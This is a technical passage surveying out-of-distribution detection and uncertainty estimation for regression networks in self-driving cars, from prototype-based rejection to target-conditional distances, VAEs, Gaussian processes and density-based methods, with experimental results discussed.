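Unlike a softmax over distances, this loss has a separate term for each wrong bin, so an amount common to all the distances does not cancel. Burruss and colleagues can therefore derive a rejection probability from it:

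P(reject | x) = product over all bins j of 1 / (1 + exp(λ − φ_j))

If only one prototype is near the image, the product is close to 1/(1 + exp(λ − φ)), where φ is the squared distance to that prototype. The probability is 0.5 when φ equals λ and approaches 1 as the image moves further away. It is therefore the distance to the nearest prototype, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Burruss and colleagues flag an image when the probability reaches 0.6, which corresponds to a squared distance of about λ + 0.4.

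The formula is slightly less likely to reject an image that falls between two bins. An image with a squared distance of λ from two prototypes gets a rejection probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5. This suits steering, where many valid images fall near the edge of a bin.

### Black lines across the track

Burruss and colleagues trained the network on 4,200 images from a 1:10 scale car. They then laid black lines across the track at four places, which earlier researchers had done to make steering networks turn the wrong way. The car approached the lines at 0.5 metres per second and stopped if the rejection probability passed the threshold. For comparison, they drove the car with a version of DAVE-2 that had ten softmax outputs for the same bins and could not stop the car. They did 12 runs with each network.

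| Outcome | Prototype network | Softmax network |
|---|---|---|
| Car left the lane | 2 | 8 |
| Car completed the track | 3 | 4 |
| Car stopped safely | 7 | not possible |

The car left the lane in 2 of 12 runs with the prototype network and 8 of 12 with the softmax network, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Most of the difference comes from the car stopping in seven of the prototype network's runs. In the five runs where it kept driving, the car left the lane twice. The softmax network, which had no detector, completed four runs, so some of the seven stops may have been unnecessary. Burruss and colleagues report no runs on a clean track, so it is unclear how often the car stops when nothing is wrong.

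Burruss and colleagues did test recorded images, including 1,028 that showed the lines. The prototype network had a precision of 96.4% (the share of flagged images that really showed lines) and a recall of 90.8% (the share of images with lines that it flagged). An autoencoder that flags images it reconstructs poorly had a precision of 88.5% and a recall of 90%. Both missed about one in ten images with lines, but the prototype network raised fewer false alarms, about 35 compared with 120, as calculated from these percentages. They do not give the number of clean images in the test, so the false positive rates cannot be calculated.

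The prototype network is also fast. On a desktop computer it took 44 milliseconds per image, whereas the original DAVE-2 took 65 and the autoencoder another 53. Part of the speedup comes from the new network having no fully connected layers, which is unrelated to detection.

Black lines were the only anomaly in the steering test, and Burruss and colleagues leave changes in brightness and blocked views to future work. They also chose the threshold of 0.6 by experiment, so it may not suit other anomalies.

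### The costs of binning

Ten bins make steering coarse. If the car always steers at the midpoint of the chosen bin, the angle can be off by up to 3°. An even number of equal bins also puts an edge at 0°, so the car can steer 3° left or right but not straight ahead.

A standard remedy, given in *Regression as Classification*, is to output the average of the midpoints weighted by the class probabilities. Equal probabilities for −3° and 3° then give 0°. *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), which trains small networks to store scientific data, uses this average with 256 bins. Over a 60° range, 256 bins would each be about a quarter of a degree wide, but 4,200 training images would average only 16 per bin.

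The bin edges are also arbitrary. Images of a 5.9° bend and a 6.1° bend, on either side of an edge, look almost the same, but the loss pulls them towards different prototypes and pushes each away from the other's. The loss also penalises closeness to the next bin as much as closeness to the bin at the opposite end of the range, so training does nothing to preserve the order of the angles.

People often choose the edges by hand. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) sorted 33,608 of Udacity's driving images into left, straight and right. They set the threshold after looking at a histogram and talking to experts. This threshold put 70% of the images in the straight class and 15% in each of the others. A different one would have changed the class centres.

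Images are also scarce at the ends of the range. In the Udacity data, the most extreme angles lie more than seven standard deviations from the mean. The shortage would be severe even with less extreme data. If 4,200 angles followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 11°, about 870 would fall in the bin from 0° to 6°, but only about 48 in the bin from 24° to 30°. The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which for 50 features exists only if the matrix is computed from at least 51 images, so the outer bin could not have its own distance.

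Sharing one covariance matrix across all the bins avoids this problem, as it does for classes. But this assumes that features vary around their mean in the same way for hairpins as for straight roads, and the outer bin's mean still comes from 48 images, many of which may be consecutive frames of the same bend. Using bins with equal numbers of images doesn't help much either. With ten such bins, the outermost would cover everything beyond 14°, while the two on either side of 0° would each be less than 3° wide.

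Burruss and colleagues don't need a covariance matrix, because they train the features to suit straight-line distance. The outer prototypes are still learned from few images. Burruss and colleagues also expect more missed anomalies with many bins and more false alarms with few, though they don't test this. The geometry supports their expectation, because the detector accepts any image within a certain distance of a prototype, so with more prototypes it accepts more of the feature space. With fewer bins, each prototype represents a wider range of roads, so valid images lie further from it.

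### Letting the centre move with the angle

A bin treats all angles within 6° of each other as the same and then jumps. A target-conditional centre changes smoothly instead. It is the expected feature vector for a given target value y, and it comes with a covariance matrix that describes the scatter around it:

μ(y) = average of h(x) over images with target y

Σ(y) = covariance of h(x) over images with target y

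The squared distance from this centre is

D²(x, y) = (h(x) − μ(y))ᵀ Σ(y)⁻¹ (h(x) − μ(y))

Nobody knows the correct angle while the car is driving, so the detector uses the network's prediction ŷ in place of y.

In the two-direction example, the distance to the overall mean gave the valid 44° turn a score of 16 and the reflection a score of 9. With the moving centre, the turn scores 0 because its features are exactly at the centre for 44°. The network predicts 0° for the reflection, whose features are three standard deviations from the centre for 0° in the direction that doesn't affect the angle, so it still scores 9. The calculation leaves out the direction that determines the prediction because it has no variance once the prediction is fixed. The detector now gives the reflection a higher score than the valid turn.

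This correction can require little extra computation when the output is a weighted sum of the features and the centre is a linear function of the prediction, fitted to the training images. In that case, D²(x, ŷ) equals Q(x), the overall Mahalanobis distance minus (ŷ − m)²/s². A detector that already computes the overall distance needs only one more subtraction.

The fit uses the network's predictions rather than the human driver's angles because predictions tend to be less extreme than the angles they approximate. A centre fitted to human angles would be slightly off when the detector looks it up with a prediction. If the network explains 90% of the variance in the human angles, this error gives the valid 44° turn a score of 1.6 instead of 0.

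Conditioning on the angle stops sharp turns from adding to the score, but it does not make the reflection easier to detect when there are many features, because Q still varies too much among familiar images.

*MOOD* offers some indirect support for removing the target's influence. One of its 15 detectors, which uses the length of the feature vector, had an average AUROC of 0.500, the same as chance. A possible explanation in the paper is that length depends on the size of the target rather than on how familiar the input is. Length does depend on the target in the simplified model of regression collapse, where it is proportional to the target's distance from its mean.

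### Fitting a centre that follows a curve

Every training image helps to fit a linear centre, so the centre for a 44° turn does not depend only on the few turns that sharp. But a linear centre fits badly if features change nonlinearly with the angle. Suppose one feature responds to sharp bends in either direction and equals z², where z is the angle in standard deviations from the mean. If the angles follow a Gaussian, this feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and the best linear fit is the constant 1. A valid 44° turn with z = 4 has a feature value of 16, so its squared distance is (16 − 1)²/2 = 112.5, whereas it would be 0 with a centre that follows the curve.

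A weighted average can follow a curve:

μ(y) = sum of K(y − yᵢ) h(xᵢ) / sum of K(y − yᵢ)

The sums run over the training images, and the weight K is largest when the angle yᵢ of a training image is close to y. This works like binning without bin edges, but as with binning, there are few images at the ends of the range. A small neural network that maps the angle to the expected features is a compromise, since it can fit a curve and still learn from all the data.

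*Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a similar idea for classifiers. After training the classifier, it fits a separate model that estimates the feature values from the predicted class probabilities. The method needs no OOD images and leaves the classifier unchanged. For steering, the separate model would estimate the features from the predicted angle.

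However well the centre fits, the score ignores how common the angle is. The joint density of features and target splits into two parts:

−log p(h, y) = −log p(h | y) − log p(y)

A target-conditional distance measures only p(h | y). If the training set contains only bends of around 20°, a straight road can still lie exactly on the centre for 0° and have a distance of 0. A detector needs a separate estimate of p(y) to flag such an input.

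### The variational autoencoder for regression

One type of network already contains a target-conditional distance. A variational autoencoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and rebuilds the image from it. The encoder outputs a Gaussian over codes, with mean m(x) and covariance S(x). In the ordinary version, training keeps these Gaussians close to the prior, a fixed Gaussian that is the same for every image.

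Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Variational AutoEncoder For Regression*, let the prior depend on the target. They wanted to predict people's ages from brain scans, so the target c is an age, and the prior is

p(z | c) = N(uc, σ²I)

where u is a vector of length 1. The centre of the prior moves along a straight line as the age increases, and the other directions remain free to describe other differences between brains. A regression network predicts the age from the same scan.

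The loss has three parts: a penalty for predicting the wrong age, a penalty for rebuilding the scan badly, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior for the predicted age. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians in d dimensions, where the prior has mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, it equals

½ [ (m − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (m − μ_c) + tr(Σ_c⁻¹S) − d + ln(det Σ_c / det S) ]

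The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the code's mean to the target-conditional centre. The rest compares the widths of the two Gaussians. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the prior has the same variance in every direction, so the distance simplifies to ‖m − uc‖²/σ².

The turn example also applies here. Suppose the code has two numbers, with u = (1, 0) and σ = 1, and the target is measured in standard deviations. The valid turn has a predicted target of 4 and a code of (4, 0), so its distance term is 0. The reflection has a predicted target of 0 and a code of (0, 3), so its distance term is 9.

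The regression network outputs a Gaussian over ages instead of a single age, and the loss averages the divergence over that Gaussian. If the predicted age has variance v, the average squared distance is ‖m − uĉ‖²/σ² + v/σ², where ĉ is the mean prediction. An uncertain prediction therefore raises the score even when the code is exactly at uĉ.

Zhao and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but their results suggest that the moving prior need not reduce accuracy. On scans from 245 healthy people aged 18 to 86, the typical error was 6.9 years with the moving prior and 7.0 years for the regression network alone. When a table of brain measurements replaced the scans, the errors were 9.0 and 10.3 years.

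### Detection in emergency braking

Cai and colleagues used this kind of network in 2021 to monitor an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. The target is the distance to the car ahead, which the network estimates from a camera image. Their score is not a latent distance. It is a reconstruction error that gives more weight to the pixels that matter for the prediction:

score = average over all pixels of r · (x − x̂)²

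Here x̂ is the rebuilt image and r is the relevance of the pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes r by working backwards through the regression network from the predicted distance. Weighting by r addresses a common weakness of autoencoders, which rebuild fine detail badly even where it has no effect on the prediction. For every camera frame, the detector draws several codes from the encoder's Gaussian and rebuilds an image from each. It then turns the scores into an alarm using conformal p-values and a martingale, which accumulate evidence of unusual inputs.

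The training data had light rain and distances spread evenly from 0 to 50 metres. The average error on familiar test images was 6 centimetres. Cai and colleagues then tested one case each of covariate shift, target shift and a change in how the car ahead looks at a given distance. Each cell in the table gives a result out of 50 drives, with ten codes per frame.

| Change | Weighted by relevance? | False alarms | Missed drives |
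|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier rain | No | 0 | 0 |
| Heavier rain | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| No training data from 15 to 45 metres | No | not measured | 11 |
| No training data from 15 to 45 metres | Yes | not measured | 2 |
| Car ahead twice the usual size | No | 0 | 0 |
| Car ahead twice the usual size | Yes | 3 | 0 |

The rain test was fairly easy because the simulator's rain setting ranged from 0 to 20 in training and from 30 to 100 in the test. The network's error in heavy rain could exceed 15 metres, so the alarms were useful.

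The missing distances recreate the gap in the middle of the target range with real images. Relevance weighting cut the missed drives from 11 to 2, but some of this improvement may come from the detector raising alarms more readily in general. The weighted score raised more false alarms than the plain one in the other tests, and there are no false alarm figures for the network trained without those distances.

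The weighted score also depends on the target. Towards the end of a normal drive, the car ahead fills more of the image, so more pixels become relevant and the score rises even though nothing is wrong. Sharp turns cause a more severe form of this problem when the score is the distance to a single mean.

Cai and colleagues report no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. Their experiments therefore show that an autoencoder can detect these changes, but not that conditioning it on the target helps.

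### The later version and its missing score

In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the same researchers, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, do use a distance between latent codes, but only for classifiers. They average the codes of the training examples in each class and score a new input by its squared distance from the average of its predicted class. According to the paper, this score "cannot be used for regression since the target variable is continuous". For emergency braking they again use reconstruction error, and the reported results match those from 2021.

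The latent distance did well in their tests. They trained one classifier to identify gearbox faults from vibrations under a light load, and its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5% under a heavy load. The latent distance detected the heavy load with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.581 for the reconstruction error. In another test, the network learned six handwritten digits and had to flag the other four. The latent distance reached 0.870 and the reconstruction error 0.878, while an autoencoder that ignored the class labels reached 0.723. These results are evidence that the label helps for classifiers.

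A continuous target has no classes to average separately, but the latent code can still have a centre that depends on the target value. In the 2022 braking network, two fully connected layers called the latent generator turn the predicted distance into the 1,024 numbers that condition the latent code. Because these layers are not limited to a straight line, the centre can follow a curve as the predicted distance changes. A regression version of the score would use the code's squared distance from that centre, or the whole divergence, and the network already computes everything needed for either. Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 paper reports such a score, so they don't show whether it would beat reconstruction error.

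### When the prediction picks the wrong centre

A target-conditional score for a new image depends on the network's own prediction, and predictions are least reliable on OOD images. Suppose the road is straight, but a strange shadow shifts the features by two standard deviations in the direction that determines the angle. The network predicts 22°, and the detector compares the features with the centre for 22°. They match, so the score is 0 even though the predicted steering angle is badly wrong.

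This blind spot is unavoidable with last-layer features. The prediction is a weighted sum of those features, so the centre always matches them in the direction that determines the angle. The distance to the overall mean would at least have given the image a score of 4.

An experiment with deliberately altered images suggests that latent codes can have the same problem. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) slightly changed the pixels of braking images so that the network would predict a distance of around 100 metres. In one simulated drive the error reached almost 20 metres and the car crashed. They plotted the latent codes of altered images and found them in the region that belongs to the wrong prediction. The codes were therefore probably close to the centre for that prediction,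 though they did not measure the distance.

The detector caught these images by their reconstruction error, because the decoder rebuilt a distant car from the misplaced code while the camera image showed a nearby one. Over 100 normal and 100 altered drives, it raised no false alarms and missed none of the altered drives at any of six settings, with average delays of one to nine frames at 20 frames per second. Reconstruction avoids the circularity because it compares the decoder's output with the camera image, which does not depend on the prediction. The test favoured the detector, however, because the alterations targeted only the regression network. Cai and colleagues leave to future work alterations that might also fool the detector.

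An alternative is to ignore the prediction and take the smallest distance over all possible angles, as Lee and colleagues do over all classes. This is not clearly better, because it can miss a disagreement between the prediction and the features. Suppose the network predicts 22°, but a layer some way before the output has features typical of a straight road, and features in that layer normally scatter around their centre by the equivalent of 5.5°. The distance from the centre for 22° gives a score of (22/5.5)² = 16, while the smallest distance over all angles is 0 because the features fit a straight road perfectly.

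A target-conditional distance can therefore catch errors that affect the prediction but not the features, but it misses errors that affect both in the same way. This makes it better to use features that share as little computation as possible with the prediction. In the 2020 braking network, the encoder and the regression network share their convolutional layers, so an altered image can easily cause errors in both. The 2022 version trains the regression network first and then a separate encoder. An image that causes an error in one might not affect the other, and the latent distance would then be large.

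Developers can use recorded drives to measure how much the circularity hides, because the recordings include the human driver's angle y. For every OOD recording, they can compute both D²(x, y) and D²(x, ŷ). If the score is high with the human's angle but low with the network's, using the predicted angle to choose the centre has concealed the error.

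## Can a regressor's own uncertainty be made to grow with distance?

In ordinary linear regression, the uncertainty of a prediction already grows with the input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the training data, and computing this distance doesn't require class labels. This matters for steering because the output of a typical steering network is a linear function of its last-layer features.

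### Leverage in linear regression

Suppose each of N training images has an angle yᵢ = w·hᵢ + b + noise, where the noise is independent from image to image and has variance σ². Least squares estimates w and b from the data. If μ is the mean feature vector, the prediction for a new image x is

ŷ(x) = ȳ + ŵ·(h(x) − μ)

where ȳ is the mean training angle and ŵ the estimated weights. Different noise would have given a slightly different ȳ and ŵ. The variance of ȳ is σ²/N, because it averages N independent errors. The covariance matrix of ŵ is σ²S⁻¹/(N − 1), where S is the covariance matrix of the features, computed with N − 1 in the denominator. The errors in ȳ and ŵ are uncorrelated, because the deviations hᵢ − μ sum to zero, so the variances add:

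variance of ŷ(x) = σ² · [ 1/N + D²(x)/(N − 1) ]

D is the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, and statisticians call the quantity in square brackets the leverage. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the identity for training points, and the same algebra works for new ones. A training point's leverage also shows how much its recorded angle affects its own prediction. With a leverage of 0.17, changing the recorded angle by 1° moves the fitted angle by 0.17°. Only new points can have a leverage above 1.

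In the two-direction example, the valid 44° turn had a squared distance of 16 and the reflection had 9. With N = 100 and a noise standard deviation of 2°, their leverages are 0.172 and 0.101, so their predictions have standard deviations of 0.83° and 0.64°. For an image exactly at the mean, the prediction's standard deviation is 0.2°.

The rare turn still ranks above the reflection, but here for a sound reason, because the fit has to extrapolate to reach 44°. An error in the slope of the fitted line shifts the prediction four times as much at four standard deviations from the mean as at one. The reflection's 0.64° allows for a small error in the weight of a feature that shouldn't affect the angle, but not for the possibility that a reflection breaks the linear relation altogether, since the formula assumes that the relation holds everywhere.

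### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer applies the same idea to a trained network. It keeps the features fixed and treats the output weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance τ² for each weight. If the feature vector includes a constant 1 for the intercept, the variance of the prediction after training is

v(x) = h(x)ᵀ (HᵀH/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ h(x)

where H has one row for each training image. As τ grows, v(x) approaches the variance given by the leverage. Its ranking of images, and therefore its AUROC, then matches that of the distance to a single mean.

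It also has the same weakness. After training only on bends of around 20° to the left and right, it is most certain about a straight road. This is correct if the relation is truly linear, because the two groups of bends determine the line between them very precisely, but linearity is a strong assumption for a neural network's features.

The prior does keep the uncertainty well defined in directions where a collapsed network's training features don't vary. If one unit of distance along the line of features corresponds to 11°, τ = 11° is a reasonable choice. An image whose features stray by 0.05 in an unused direction then gets a standard deviation of 0.55° from that direction. The prior has the same effect as adding σ²/(Nτ²) to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. With 100,000 images, this term is about 0.0000003, far less than the 0.01 that erased the stray image's signal in the earlier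 example.

The absolute size of the uncertainty is less useful. With 100,000 images instead of 100, the standard deviation for the 44° turn falls from 0.83° to 0.03°, which is negligible next to 2° of noise. A detector should therefore use v(x) alone, without adding the noise. Even 0.03° is probably too low, because neighbouring video frames have correlated errors, so 100,000 frames contain much less information than 100,000 independent images.

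### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process drops the assumption of linearity and assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A kernel defines how similar:

k(h, h′) = s² exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the output before any training, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. After training, the variance of the prediction is

v(x) = s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

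where k lists the kernel values between x and each training image, and K holds those between the training images. Far from all the training images, k is close to zero and the variance returns to s². With a single noise-free training example, the standard deviation is 47% of s at half a length scale from the example, 80% at one length scale and 99% at two.

This can reveal that straight roads are missing from the training data. Suppose one noise-free example represents each group of bends, at −20° and 20°, and s is 20°. With a length scale of 5°, the standard deviation for a straight road is almost the full 20°. With a length scale of 40°, it is only 3.5°. The result therefore depends heavily on the length scale, which is usually set during training.

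Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, so deep kernel learning applies the kernel to a network's features and trains the kernel and network together. An exact Gaussian process with N training examples has to invert an N × N matrix, which is too slow for large N. One approximation replaces the training set with a small number of learned inducing points. Another, random Fourier features, replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random cosine functions and fits a linear model to their outputs.

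### Feature collapse

The uncertainty from a Gaussian process on learned features depends on the quality of those features. In feature collapse, the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same feature vector as familiar ones, so the Gaussian process assigns it low uncertainty. This differs from neural regression collapse, which describes where the training features lie.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that deep kernel learning encourages feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to nearly the same features. The loss contains the log determinant of K + σ²I, where K is the kernel matrix and σ² is the noise variance. For two training images with s = 1, noise variance 0.01 and kernel value r, the determinant is 1.01² − r². It falls from 1.02 to 0.04 as r rises from 0 to 0.99,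 so moving the two feature vectors together lowers this part of the loss. Near the end of training, the data-fit term is roughly constant, but the determinant term still favors moving features together. In a two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network collapsed the whole plane onto a line and mapped a point from an empty region onto one of the classes.

The usual remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

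a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖, with a greater than 0

A function with both limits is bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small input changes from causing large jumps in the output. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which output x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the block scales them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation controls c by scaling down any weight matrix whose largest stretch factor exceeds a cap.

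The guarantee is weak in practice. With the cap at c = 0.9, one block can shrink a distance tenfold, and ten blocks can shrink it ten-billionfold. For photographs, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the cap to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but above 1 there is no guaranteed lower limit on distances. They also acknowledge that the steps that reduce an image's resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. Any continuous function that compresses tens of thousands of pixel values into 640 features must give some different images the same vector.

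The limits seem to help anyway. One deep kernel method, trained on CIFAR-10, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498 without the limits and 0.959 with them. Another method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a different type of network in the tests without the limits, so the limits may not explain the whole gain. An ordinary softmax classifier with the better type of network reached 0.932.

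Preserving pixel distances also has a drawback for steering. A passing cloud can change every pixel without affecting the correct angle, while a faded lane marking can matter more but changes only a few.

### DUQ, SNGP and DUE

Three methods combine such limits with a distance-based output, and one of them needs classes. DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), learns a centroid e_c for each class and computes

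K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / 2nℓ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in the centroid and ℓ is a length scale. The class with the largest K_c is the prediction, and the distance to its centroid is the uncertainty. A penalty on the gradient of the summed K_c discourages collapse. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces this penalty with a network whose design controls both limits directly, but the centroids remain.

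DUQ's loss trains each K_c to indicate whether an image belongs to class c, so it can't extend to a continuous target. A steering version would need to divide the angles into bins, much like the prototype network of Burruss and colleagues.

SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, approximated by random Fourier features. It does not use centroids. The longer *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a classifier's uncertainty should reflect both its distance from the decision boundary and its distance from the training data. A steering network has no decision boundary, so only the distance from the training data applies.

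SNGP's variance has the same form as that of a Bayesian last layer, with random cosines in place of the features, so it shrinks as the training set grows, even where there are no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional regression task with no training inputs between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 examples, but with a million it was no wider than around the data.

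DUE, the paper's own method, uses inducing points instead, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed similar at both sizes. On CIFAR-10 it needed only ten inducing points, which made training about 3% slower than for an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.958, compared with 0.940 for both SNGP and DUQ. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.967 but required five times as much computation.

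Later tests on gaps in the training data are less favourable. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025), SNGP's uncertainty again failed to grow in a gap where the other methods' uncertainty did. In another test, with a quadratic function, neither SNGP's nor DUE's uncertainty grew as much as an exact Gaussian process's. Some of DUE's inducing points, which stand in for training data, lay far from any training example, and this may partly explain its result.

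Uncertainty may grow with distance even without special training. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares SNGP with a Bayesian last layer added after ordinary training. On a toy classification task with three clusters of 200 points, both methods' variance grew with distance from the clusters. The points were two-dimensional, so the experiment doesn't test for feature collapse in images.

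DUE's main regression test uses medical data on about 750 infants to predict the effect of a treatment on each child. The model passes its most uncertain cases to an expert, which is a form of selective prediction, and the error is measured only on the remaining cases.

| Method | 10% passed on at random | 10% passed on by uncertainty | Shifted data, 50% at random | Shifted data, 50% by uncertainty |
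|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout at test time | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column, though partly because it was more accurate to begin with. On the original data, using its uncertainty cut the error by 47%, compared with about a third for the other two methods. On the shifted data, where OOD detection matters more, using uncertainty cut the error by 36% for DUE and 45% for dropout.

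These are tables of patient data, and success on them may not carry over to camera images. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on architecture and training choices.

### Natural Posterior Networks

Other methods estimate the density of the features and use it to set the uncertainty of the prediction. The density becomes part of the model's output, unlike a density fitted after training and used as a separate OOD score.

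The Natural Posterior Network, by Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, treats density as a count of similar examples. The network reduces an image to a short feature vector z, and a normalizing flow (an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one) estimates its density p(z). The evidence for the prediction is

n(x) = B · p(z)

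where B is a fixed budget. A density integrates to 1 over the whole feature space, so raising the evidence around the training data leaves less for everywhere else. An earlier version for classifiers needed one density per class, but this one needs only one in total, so it works for a continuous target.

The model then combines the network's angle ŷ(x) with a default angle y₀ that counts as n₀ examples:

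prediction = (n₀y₀ + n(x)ŷ(x)) / (n₀ + n(x))

For a given noise variance σ², the variance of the mean angle is σ²/(n₀ + n(x)). Leverage has a similar interpretation. In the linear example, the 44° turn has a leverage of 0.172, so its prediction is as uncertain as an average of about six images, while the prediction for an image at the mean is as uncertain as an average of all 100.

Suppose the default is 0° with n₀ = 1, and the network predicts 22°. The combined prediction is 21.98° with evidence of 1,000 and 2° with evidence of 0.1. Charpentier and colleagues recommend choosing a default that suits a model without knowledge, but no steering angle is safe on every road. A car that falls back towards 0° on an unfamiliar hairpin will drive off the road. For steering, the evidence is therefore more useful as a warning than for changing the angle.

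Charpentier and colleagues prove that the evidence approaches zero as an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number. The proof assumes ReLU activations, a density with bounded derivatives and a condition on the network's weights that they consider realistic. But pixel values have a maximum, so a camera can't produce arbitrarily large inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee low evidence for unfamiliar camera images, such as those of snow, a reflection or a kitchen.

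### Density-Regression

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Regression*, leave the predicted angle alone and use the density only to widen its spread. Their network outputs a Gaussian over the target with

mean = −m(z) / exp(g(z))

variance = 1 / (2 · p(z) · exp(g(z)))

where m and g are linear functions of the features. A hundredfold drop in density therefore makes the standard deviation ten times as large, unless g compensates. Training has three steps. The first trains the whole network without the density, the second fits a normalizing flow to the frozen features, and the third retrains only the output layer with the density included.

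Density can vary far more than the error. Suppose the features lie on a line, the training angles follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 11°, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2° at every angle. By symmetry, the best linear g is a constant. The fitted model predicts a standard deviation of 1.7° for a straight road and 92° for a valid 44° turn, although the true value is 2° in both cases. The linear model with 100 images added less than 1° of uncertainty for the same turn.

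Bui and Liu test their method under changes in place, product and scene. They measure calibration error, which compares each stated confidence level with how often the true value falls within the corresponding interval. They also report sharpness, which measures the average predicted spread.

For hourly temperature forecasts, the models were trained on data from one weather station and tested on another. Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error at the new station, 0.23, close to the ensemble's 0.25 and DUE's 0.27. This did not come from wider predictions on the new data, since its average spread was 0.09 at both stations, even though its typical error rose from 0.08 to 0.14. When the models were trained to predict the quality of red wine and tested on white, Density-Regression's error rose from 0.60 to 0.81 while its spread fell from 1.16 to 1.07.

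The test closest to driving is depth estimation, where the network predicts the distance to every point in an image. The models trained on 27,000 indoor images, and the OOD images came from outdoor driving.

| Method | Error indoors | Error outdoors | Spread indoors | Spread outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a density | 0.038 | 0.358 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.038 | 0.401 | 0.040 | 0.136 |
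| Density-Regression | 0.036 | 0.360 | 0.038 | 0.136 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.344 | 0.042 | 0.132 |

Density-Regression's spread did grow this time, but only by a factor of 3.6, while its error grew by a factor of ten. The spread of the network without a density grew by a factor of 2.5, so much of the growth doesn't depend on the density. Density-Regression had the lowest calibration error outdoors, but it was 20.7, up from 0.08 indoors. The ensemble's was 22.6, and the comparison doesn't report variation between runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

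Density-Regression's clearer advantage is speed, as it was about five times faster than the ensemble. Bui and Liu list as limitations that Density-Regression takes longer to train and that it depends on the density actually being lower for OOD inputs.

### What "distance aware" means

Bui and Liu prove that Density-Regression is distance aware, which sounds like the property a steering detector needs. Their definition requires uncertainty to be a monotonic function of the average distance from a new feature vector to all the training features.

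This definition gives the wrong answer for the training set that contains only left and right bends. The average distance to the training data is 20° from a straight road but 20.8° from a 20° bend, because half of the training data lie on the opposite side from the bend. A distance-aware model must therefore be at least as certain about the straight road, which is absent from the training data, as about the bend. A good density estimate violates the definition because it detects the gap between the left and right bends.

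The proof avoids such cases by assuming that the density is a single Gaussian in one dimension. In two dimensions, the result can fail even for a single Gaussian. In the example that introduced the Mahalanobis distance, image B was 2.83 from the mean in the direction where the data vary least. An image 4 units from the mean in the direction where they vary most is farther from the training data on average than B, but the density there is much higher.

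A companion theorem states that the predicted variance goes to zero as the distance to the training data goes to zero, and to infinity as the distance goes to infinity. The first limit is of little use because the average distance can be zero only if all the training features are identical, and an ordinary density has a finite peak, so the variance never reaches zero. The second limit is more meaningful, but like the theorem of Charpentier and colleagues, it concerns inputs infinitely far away.

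*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest training point instead. By that measure, the straight road is more than 10° from the data, while a typical 20° bend is very close to it. No one can check that uncertainty grows with distance at every input, so *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) uses samples to estimate the share of directions in which uncertainty rises as an input moves away from the nearest training point.

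The nearest training point also gives a simple bound on the error. Suppose that neither the correct angle nor the predicted one can change by more than L degrees per unit of distance in feature space. If the nearest training example is at distance d and the network's error there is e, then

error at x ≤ e + 2Ld

With L = 10, d = 0.5 and e = 1°, the error is at most 11°. The bound doesn't require classes, and it grows with distance by construction. But it is often very loose, and L for the correct angle is unknown. Feature collapse can also make the bound fail, because no value of L is large enough when two images require different angles but share a feature vector.

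### Ensembles and diverse predictions

An ensemble has no built-in notion of distance. It consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and its variance is

average of (μᵢ − μ)² + average of σᵢ²

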